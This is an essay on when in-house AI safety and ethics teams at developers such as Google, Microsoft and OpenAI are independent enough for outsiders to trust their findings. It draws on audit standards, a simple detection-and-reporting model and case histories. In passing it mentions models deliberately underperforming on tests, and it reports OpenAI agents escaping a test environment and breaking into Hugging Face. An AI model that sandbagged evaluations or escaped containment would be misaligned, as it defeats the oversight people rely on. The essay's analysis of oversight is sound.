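# When in-house AI safety and ethics teams are independent enough for outsiders to rely on their findings

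## What a safety team must have before its word counts as assurance

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have safety teams that look for dangers in those models. The teams test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether the filters around it block harmful requests. Some of this work is red-teaming, in which staff act as attackers and try to get the model to do things it should refuse. Before a release, the team tells executives what it found, and in some companies it also advises on whether to go ahead.

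Ethics teams, which some companies call responsible AI teams, spend more of their time on products and policy. They ask whether a product treats some groups worse than others, or whether the company should sell to a particular buyer. Google DeepMind, for instance, has an interdisciplinary committee that oversees its human rights policy. According to *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), that committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

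The public learns about most of this from documents the developer writes. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, released with the model, describes the tests and their results. The developer asks customers, governments and everyone else to believe these results, but the company that pays the testers wants the model to pass. The findings may well be right, but outsiders lack a reason to think the company would have published something different if the model had been dangerous.

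### Why outsiders cannot just run the tests again

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, gives several reasons why public information is not enough to judge a model's safety. Published results rarely include the exact test conditions, so readers cannot tell whether the results carry over to real use or whether someone softened or withheld a bad one. Companies keep some models for internal use and give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails, so a test of the public product can miss the riskiest version. Some secrecy is also legitimate, since a full account of how a model could help with a chemical weapon might help someone make one. And as models improve, they may become more likely to underperform on tests deliberately, which is hard to notice from the final answers alone.

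Developers sometimes let outsiders study their models, usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even a careful outside study can describe a model that its maker has already replaced, since major models came out roughly every 110 days, according to a 2024 estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

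*Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers and stand to gain from more outside checking. Its claims about missing information are still fairly easy to accept, because they mostly concern what companies choose not to publish.

### Assurance and independence

Auditors and accountants have spent decades on the question of when a checker's findings can be relied on, and two of their rulebooks supply most of the vocabulary. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), are written for internal auditors, staff who check a company's risk controls and report to its board of directors instead of its management. *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) is the international accountants' code as the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) applies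 it to its members.

The IIA defines assurance as a statement meant to raise stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance and risk management, measured against established criteria. That definition is a little weak for AI safety, because a statement can raise confidence without justifying it. In the stricter sense, assurance is evidence that gives outsiders justified confidence in a company's claim, here that a model or practice is safe.

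The IIA's mention of criteria matters, though, because in AI the criteria often come from the developer's own safety framework. A checker can then truthfully confirm that the company followed its rules even if those rules are too lax. The IIA counts the public among an organisation's stakeholders, but internal auditors give their assurance to the board and management, so a member of the public who wants to rely on it needs something more.

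The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that stop auditors from working without bias. Independence depends on the auditors' position in the company, whereas objectivity is an unbiased attitude in the individual auditor. A tester can be objective in a team that has no independence, but outsiders then cannot see that the tester is objective.

Under the accountants' code, independence has two parts. Independence of mind (the IIA calls this independence "in fact") means that nothing compromises the checker's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the checker's integrity or objectivity had suffered. The code describes this imaginary third party as someone who weighs all the relevant facts and knows enough to judge them impartially, though not necessarily an accountant.

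The code also contains a list of five threats to a checker's judgement, and it is easy to find each of them in an AI safety team:

- Self-interest: testers may own shares in the developer that gain value from a successful launch.
- Self-review: the people who built a safeguard may also be the people who evaluate it.
- Advocacy: whoever writes the system card is also helping to present the company's case for release.
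- Familiarity: testers work for years alongside the engineers whose models they judge.
- Intimidation: the code's own example is a threat of dismissal over a disagreement about how to report financial information.

In accounting, the duty to be independent falls on accountants in public practice, who serve outside clients, when they do audits and other assurance work. Accountants on a company's payroll must be honest and objective, but they are also responsible for furthering their employer's legitimate goals, and they may promote its position as long as they say nothing false or misleading. They can prepare information that others rely on, but nobody treats them as the independent check on it.

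US audit rules allow an employee's finding to support an outsider's conclusion once someone outside has closely assessed the employee. Under AS 2605, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors, a company's outside auditor can use the work of its internal auditors. According to the IIA's commentary on the rule, the outside auditor should first assess how competent and objective the internal auditors are, in light of how much weight their work will carry. The PCAOB lists a current version of the rule that applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

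### Who does the checking

People who work with standards commonly classify checks by the checker's relationship to what is being checked. In first-party checking, an organisation checks itself. In second-party checking, someone with a stake in the transaction does it, as when a bank tests a chatbot before buying it. In third-party checking, a body that is neither the seller nor the buyer does it. An in-house safety team is a first party however senior its boss, and so is internal audit, even though it reports to the board. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. They try to combine a third party's independence with a first party's view of the developer's work.

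The combination of access and independence is attractive because the two rarely occur together. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company's own statements can draw on deep insider access but lack the credibility of a party with no conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no conflict but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Gomez and colleagues point out that giving outsiders the technical access that makes a check better also adds to the security risk, since every extra person who can reach a model's internals is another route by which those internals could leak.

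How much of a disadvantage outsiders face depends on what they examine. Gomez and colleagues rate checks on the model itself as the most expensive kind, because they need scarce specialists and become outdated quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. They rate checks on governance (who can approve a release, who can override an objection) as cheap and slow to become outdated, and auditors already have methods for them. These ratings are judgements, not measured costs. If they are roughly right, outsiders are at the smallest disadvantage when they examine how a company makes decisions. Yet Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance concentrates on narrow technical questions, and they found little evidence that it reaches company-wide governance.

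### Six conditions

No standard sets out what an AI safety team needs before outsiders can rely on its findings. The rulebooks and the auditing proposals together suggest six conditions.

1. A reporting line away from the people who gain from the launch, and some power to stop a release. The IIA wants the head of internal audit to report directly to the board and to have meetings with it that executives do not attend. Schuett gives the reason. Many board members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, and a head of research whose career would benefit from a new model may play down its risks. Internal auditors only report, however, and leave the decision to others. A safety team whose warning arrives days before a launch needs a veto, or a quick route to someone who has one.

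2. Protection for jobs and budget. Under the IIA's standards the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief auditor and has a say in the chief auditor's pay. The IIA also treats a budget cut as a possible impairment of independence if it leaves the auditors unable to do their job. For a safety team the budget includes the computing power its tests run on.

3. Access to the model before release, including versions without the public safeguards, and to training records and staff. In-house teams normally have the advantage here, but it is not automatic. The IIA's examples of interference include managers who restrict access to information or hand it over late, and all of its examples concern people who already work for the company.

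4. Freedom to publish. Pressure to suppress or change findings is on the IIA's list of impairments, but an internal auditor's findings can stop at the boardroom door and still satisfy the IIA. Outsiders need them to travel further. They do not need every detail: Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted reports for the public and full ones for the board, executives and in some cases regulators.

5. Skill. Insiders know the system best, though Brundage and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate all the external risks of what they build, and they worry about groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to talk themselves out of their doubts. Knowing the model is one skill, and knowing how a criminal or a hospital might use it is another.

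6. Someone outside who can verify the work, by repeating a sample of the tests or by confirming that the other conditions hold. Verification comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, from audits that lean heavily on information the company supplies up to audits that can rule out serious deception by the company. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

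In the IIA's standards, "board" can refer to the head of the organisation and senior management if the organisation has no governing body. A safety team that reports to a "board" of that kind reports to the people it is checking, so the reporting line does not make it independent in practice.

### Putting numbers on it

Access and skill affect whether a team finds a problem, while the reporting line, job protection and freedom to publish mostly affect what happens next. DeAngelo drew the same distinction for financial auditors in 1981, defining audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, describes this as one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality.

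The idea transfers to AI models with a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the prior risk, the chance that a model has a serious problem before anyone checks it. Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that the checker finds a serious problem that exists. Let *s* be the reporting rate, the chance that a problem, once found, gets published or stops the release. A dangerous model then gets caught with probability *ds* and goes out with a "safe" report with probability 1 − *ds*. Assume that the checker never flags a safe model, so that every safe model gets a "safe" report. By Bayes' rule, the risk left after a "safe" report is

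p(1 − ds) / [p(1 − ds) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that a model is dangerous and gets a "safe" report. The denominator is the probability that a model gets a "safe" report, whether or not it is dangerous. The figures below are invented, with *p* set at 0.2, meaning one model in five has a serious problem.

| Checker | d | s | ds | Risk left after a "safe" report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
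| None | – | – | 0 | 20% |
| Skilled in-house team, free to report | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| The same team under pressure | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| Free outsider with poor access | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 13% |

If the in-house team is free to report what it finds, a clean report from it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to 4.8%, since (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.84. If the same team runs the same tests under pressure, its clean report barely changes the reader's estimate. The outsider finds half as many problems but is more useful than the team under pressure, because it reports everything it finds. At these detection rates, the in-house team is more useful than the outsider only if it reports more than half of what it finds.

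A safety team needs both skill and freedom, and more of one cannot make up for the absence of the other. Accounting research offers some evidence for this. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) compared features of companies' internal audit teams with the quality of the companies' financial reporting. Its results support the view that internal auditors monitor reporting effectively only when they are both competent and independent. This evidence is only suggestive for AI safety teams, because auditing accounts is very different from evaluating AI models, and a correlation across companies does not prove that competence and independence caused the better reporting.

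A harder problem is that readers never see *s*. A free team and a team under pressure can publish the same "safe" report. Suppose a reader knows that the team is skilled but thinks it equally likely to be free (*s* = 1) or under pressure (*s* = 0.25). The average reporting rate is 0.625 and the risk left is 11.1%. If the team is in fact free, a reader who knew that would put the risk at 4.8%. This is why accountants care whether auditors appear independent as well as whether they are. Formal structure helps less than one might hope, because nearly every company claims to have it. Abbott and colleagues cite earlier research in which 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that internal audit reports to the board's audit committee, so that arrangement cannot do much to separate the good teams from the bad ones.

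The formula understates the risk left by a team under pressure because it assumes that pressure affects only reporting. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work as well as to sign off early, and narrower tests find fewer problems. If pressure also halved the detection rate in the example, the remaining risk would rise from 16.7% to 18.4%. Allowing for false alarms changes the results less. If the free in-house team wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, its remaining risk would rise from 4.8% to 5.3%.

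Schuett regards outside audits as a complement to internal ones, and using both can reduce the risk. If the team under pressure and the poorly informed outsider both call a model safe, and their failures are unrelated, the remaining risk is 10.7%, lower than with either check alone. That assumption is generous, however, because an outsider who reruns the developer's own tests will tend to miss what the developer missed, and the second opinion then adds much less assurance.

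## Google's and Microsoft's AI ethics teams, 2020–2023

In January 2020, members of Google's Ethical AI team helped publish a method for companies to audit their own AI systems. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the team, were among the co-authors. Gebru left Google that December, against her will by her own account, and Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. Microsoft broke up one of its ethics teams in 2022 and 2023. Both teams had to bring unwelcome findings to their employers, though neither tested models for dangerous capabilities, which today's safety teams do.

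### An audit method and the power it presumed

Outside auditors often see only a model's outputs and tend to arrive after launch, when the system may already have harmed people. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit a product while its engineers are still building it. Employees can see the training data and the unfinished versions. The team would judge the product against the company's own AI principles, because no agreed public standard existed. Each of the audit's five stages produces documents.

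1. Scoping. The auditors read the product plan and confirm which principles apply. They write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact, and they barely touch the system itself.
2. Mapping. They record who is building what and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail so that the worst can be tested first.
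3. Artifact collection. They check that the paperwork exists, including a model card (how the model performs, and for whom) and a datasheet (where its data came from).
4. Testing. They feed the system inputs chosen to trigger the failures on their list, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles, agree on fixes with the engineers and write a report. The documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct how the company made its decisions.

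Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Auditors find that the smile detector may fail people who smile differently, such as some autistic people, and that its training data contains few older faces. The remedy is to retrain the detector on more varied data. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could split up a family and a miss could leave a child in danger. Raji and colleagues write that the company might stall or cancel this project.

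That last step depends on someone with the authority to cancel a project. The method is for companies that have already decided an audit is necessary, and Raji and colleagues don't address who picks the systems to audit. Their auditors need engineers to sit for interviews and hand over documents, and can sometimes make a product team write documentation it neglected. When they finish, they present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team. The findings can inform a decision to abandon a product, but none of the five stages gives the auditors a vote on that decision.

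Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They saw internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks and hoped that the documents would also help outside auditors, though the company would have to agree to release them.

### The paper on large language models

Google researchers need the company's approval before they submit a paper. According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), the company added a second review in 2020 for "sensitive topics" and asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing those topics. Three employees told Reuters that the policy began in June. The list of topics, published in Insurance Journal's version of the report, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its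 Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), included studies of bias in Google's own services. Reuters found that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager who asked for a positive tone added that the authors need not hide from the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

The paper that led to Gebru's exit was about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. She wrote it with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others, most of them at Google. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised a draft. Its authors had four main concerns:

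- Training the models uses a lot of energy, and poorer communities suffer most from the resulting climate change. The draft cited a 2019 estimate that one especially costly training method emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars do over their lifetimes.
- The training texts are too numerous for anyone to document or check for racist and abusive language.
- Money and talent go into models that manipulate language well, at the expense of research into systems that might understand it.
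- Fluent text can easily fool people.

Google had a commercial interest in the subject, since one of its own language models, BERT, already powered its search engine.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, explained the company's position in an email to staff. Platformer published it with an email from Gebru in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that Google requires two weeks for a review, but that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. By Dean's account, Gebru demanded the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback, and said that otherwise she would leave and agree on an end date. Google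 accepted this as a resignation.

Gebru's email, sent to an internal mailing list before she left, gives a different account of the same weeks. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Two months later, managers called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper. Her manager could read her the feedback from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had written it. According to Vice, she said the paper had already passed internal approval and Google gave her a choice between retracting it and taking her name off it. Fortune (2020) reported that she told Bloomberg she had offered to resign after a transition period if Google would not address her concerns. Google ended her employment immediately, citing the email to the mailing list as inconsistent with what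 it expects of a manager.

Both accounts can be partly true, since the submission may have been late and Google may also have applied an unusual standard. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned some of the research on efficiency and bias but argued that this research was not enough. On that point, the dispute was partly about how much weight the research deserved.

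The two sides agree on the facts that matter most to outsiders. Executives at a company that sells language models blocked a paper critical of language models, and the lead researcher did not know who had reviewed it. Even if Dean was right about every scientific point, outsiders could not tell whether the review was an honest quality check or suppression. It would probably fail the accountants' test of independence in appearance. The sensitive-topics policy raises the same doubt about other Google papers, because if reviewers sometimes soften criticism, readers of a mild paper cannot tell whether the problems it describes were mild.

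The paper reviewed existing research and did not report tests of a Google product, so the episode is evidence about the team's freedom to publish but little evidence about its ability to find faults through safety testing before a product launches.

### Mitchell's dismissal and what Google changed

After Gebru left, Mitchell used automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021, and the Alphabet Workers Union, of which she was a member, said it was concerned that the company was retaliating against her. Google fired her on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Mitchell had written that racism and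 sexism were at the root of Gebru's firing.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because copying files off a company network can be a security breach and can also be a way for an employee to collect evidence against an employer. Under the IIA's rule for chief auditors, executives involved in the dispute could not have decided it without the board. No public account of either departure mentions such a safeguard.

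On the day it fired Mitchell, Google told employees that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not disclose the findings. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), it promised to streamline its process for publishing research, tie part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals, add staff who work on retaining employees and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. Dean apologised for how the company had handled the matter. Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* reported that, in a recording of a staff meeting heard by Reuters, an executive said teams were trying out a risk questionnaire and most papers would need no extra vetting. In The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), Gebru responded that Google now proposed to do some of the things she had presumably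 lost her job for requesting, without holding anyone accountable.

Google also put its ethics teams under one vice president, Marian Croak, who would report to Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021). Dean and another research executive had decided to block Gebru's paper, so the reorganised group answered to one of the two people whose judgement its former leader had challenged. Streamlining the review might make it faster and more predictable, but the reporting line was no further from the people with an interest in the outcome.

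In May 2021 Croak said that Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200. A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Google declined to give figures on headcount and funding, though Croak said that the teams were still growing. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the group, said that product teams did not have to get ethics reviews from it, and that they carried on without it if it could not persuade them that ethics would improve their products. He called teams that did ask for reviews, such as YouTube, exceptions. Alex Hanna, who had left the group in February 2022, called the approval process for publications arduous and said that the outcome depended on which reviewer a paper got.

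Hanna and Lemoine were not neutral sources, since Hanna had joined the research institute Gebru founded and Google had just put Lemoine on paid leave. But Lemoine also thought Google was heading in the right direction on ethics, which makes his remark about reviews more believable. Tulsee Doshi, the group's head of product, said the reorganisation had given it more structure and more visibility among Google's leaders. She may well be right, but a product manager can still be free to ignore a visible group.

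### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote rules and principles for the whole company, and a separate ethics and society team worked out what they meant for a product under development. The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A former employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that colleagues would read the Office's principles and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. It also made a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harm a product might do.

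In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting in which John Montgomery, a vice president, explained why. He said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models into customers' hands "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider. He refused, but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

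The recording is good evidence that Microsoft made the October cut to move faster. The reasons for the March decision are less clear, because it came during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people.

In its last big project, in 2022, the team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts using an OpenAI model. It found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo of harm to artists and to Microsoft's brand, and proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

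Both statements could be accurate, since the company may have made other changes. In terms of detection and reporting, the team did detect the problem, but its finding led at most to changes that the product's owners chose, and the public learned of the memo from a leak. Platformer also notes that companies may not want such memos at all because the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see them.

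Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, both in its Office of Responsible AI and across its product teams. It still had three groups working on it after the cut. But a specialist who moves into a product team usually takes on that team's deadlines, and a larger total headcount does not make up for that loss of independence.

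Tech Brew described Google's group as it was in June 2022, and Platformer described Microsoft's in March 2023, so neither account is evidence of what those groups can do in 2026.

### Interviews with ethics staff

Google and Microsoft alone are weak evidence for a general claim. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looks for a wider pattern through interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and gave an outside view of ethics work. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, and they used pseudonyms for the interviewees and their employers.

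Few interviewees described open hostility. Product teams were mostly friendly but short of time. Product managers controlled the budgets and schedules, so ethics staff often had to ask them for money to relabel a dataset or time to test a model for fairness. Product teams tended to consult ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the launch. One interviewee said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Lemoine described the same sales pitch at Google.

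Company targets, such as revenue or monthly users, made the job harder because ethics staff had to justify changes in those terms. James, an intern, had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He did not see anyone find such evidence while he was there. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on, and James had three bosses in three months.

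People who spoke up bore the personal risk. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected that he would one day have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Several interviewees cited Gebru's case as a warning, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have had more complaints than average, although people bound by non-disclosure agreements may have had worse experiences. One co-author, Andrew Smart, works at Google and also co-wrote the 2020 audit method. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. They also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about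 responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

### Whether advisers need a veto

Microsoft's defence of its cuts implies that its ethics staff should have no veto, though neither Microsoft nor Google said so outright. The company said that people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI were accountable, "along with all of us at Microsoft", for putting its principles into practice. On this view, the people who build a product should be responsible for its harms, and specialists are there to help them. A director at an unnamed large technology company, who had never consulted its fairness team, told Ali and colleagues that a small team could not possibly keep auditing every product.

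There is some support for this in the interviews. Ethics staff complained that product teams tried to leave all the fairness work to them, and a veto might encourage that habit. The staff also said they got their best results when they joined a project early, as partners. Internal auditors in other industries have no veto either.

The argument is much stronger for improving products than for assurance. Internal auditors at least report directly to a board, which must approve the removal of their chief. No one has described comparable protection for the Google and Microsoft teams, whose employers controlled what they could publish. Outsiders can still get something to rely on from a team without a veto if it can publish its findings, because customers and regulators can then respond. If a team can neither stop a launch nor publish, how often it reports problems depends entirely on the goodwill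 of the people it is checking.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies where every new product went through a mandatory impact assessment at the start, and any product the assessment classed as a sensitive use needed a committee's approval. Advisers in such a system don't need their own veto, as long as the committee does not answer to the managers who want to launch the product.

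## OpenAI's safety teams and oversight committee

OpenAI's safety staff have had much stronger formal backing than the ethics teams at Google and Microsoft did. By the end of 2025 the company had a set of written rules for testing its models, an internal group to review the results and a board committee that could halt a release. In 2026 it paused training twice over safety concerns and shelved a model it had planned to launch. It also fired three safety researchers that autumn, and California sued it in November.

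### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI gave them four years and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, and they compete for it with the teams that build products.

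The promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company went on to acquire much more. According to a May 2024 Fortune report based on unnamed people familiar with the team, OpenAI never delivered even that amount and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Those people also said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20% or spread it over the four years.

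Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

Superalignment did research and had no say over releases, so disbanding it did not remove a check on any model. Its history is better evidence about budgets, since Leike roughly described a team that kept its name and mission but ran short of the resources it needed.

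The team's leaders had access to the top of the company. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when he and three other directors fired Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but it could not keep him out against the wishes of employees and investors.

### From a test result to a release decision

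A different team, Preparedness, tested models for dangerous capabilities. The first version of OpenAI's rules, a December 2023 "beta", assigned this team to run the evaluations and report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept this arrangement and spelled out the steps. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

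The framework concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a person with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. For Critical models, OpenAI's stated rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

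A finding travels through five steps.

1. Testers run automated evaluations on every covered model before its release. They use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools, so that they see roughly what a capable attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory work.
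3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each and how well that protection works. The group then recommends a release, more testing or a change of plan.
4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members come from the board, oversees these decisions.

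| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Find a danger and report it | Delay a release |
| Safety Advisory Group | Declare that a model has crossed a threshold; recommend against release | Bind the leadership |
| Leadership | Approve, delay or cancel a release | Overrule a halt by the committee |
| Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release | Act on a danger that nobody tells it about |

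The testers report to a group of company leaders, who report to more senior leaders. All of them work for a business that gains from the launch, and the Safety Advisory Group has committed to making its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The board committee's members are the first people in the chain who might not share that interest.

The framework does let any employee ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This is a useful protection, because many people could find out if the leadership overruled a warning. Employees can also report suspected violations under an internal policy. Outsiders get less information, because OpenAI may redact or summarise the results it publishes for major releases. It brings in outside testers only if it judges that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

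### The clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI may also loosen the safeguards it requires in a risk area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

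There is a decent argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help with cyberattacks from another company's unguarded model, a filter on OpenAI's model prevents few attacks, because attackers will use the other one. The filter still gets in the way of legitimate users.

The least careful developer determines how far the others can lower their protections. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be "more protective" than the rival. Every other developer with the same clause could do the same, so one careless firm could bring the whole industry down to 4. OpenAI itself judges whether its drop meaningfully increases the overall risk, and it does so while a competitor is taking its customers.

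The public acknowledgement is the best part of the clause, because outsiders would at least know that the standard had changed. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. The clause's conditions don't apply to those routine decisions, so a rival's release could influence one without anyone invoking the clause.

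So the testers' measurements can be honest and still stop mattering, because a report that the safeguards fall short of 8 is a reason to hold back a model only as long as the company requires an 8.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after it dissolved the Superalignment team. Altman was one of the first members but left that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. At that stage the committee's power came from OpenAI, which could presumably have taken it back.

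That changed when OpenAI restructured. It had begun as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have opposed the plan in court. In October 2025 both let it go ahead on conditions. These are the ones that matter most here, from the list that Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published:

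- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand changes to a model's safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and gets the information its directors get.
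- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.

The second condition addresses company rules that are too lax, a problem internal auditors usually cannot fix. If a committee can halt a model that has passed every internal test, it can act even when the thresholds are wrong or leadership has lowered them to match a rival.

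The conditions are weaker on who sits on the committee and what its members know. They required only two foundation directors, including the chair, to stay off the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange it. Most of the foundation's directors could therefore also sit on the board of the company they oversaw. The published list also did not protect the jobs of the employees who run the tests. Schuett's worry about part-time directors who depend on executives for information applies, because the committee cannot halt a release over a test result it never receives.

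### The pauses and the shelved model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three decisions OpenAI made over the next ten weeks are evidence that safety findings can constrain the company.

The first concerned Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, announced that after its latest internal tests and expert assessments the company could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that its largest planned training run of this kind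 was on hold while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the extra monitoring at about 20%.

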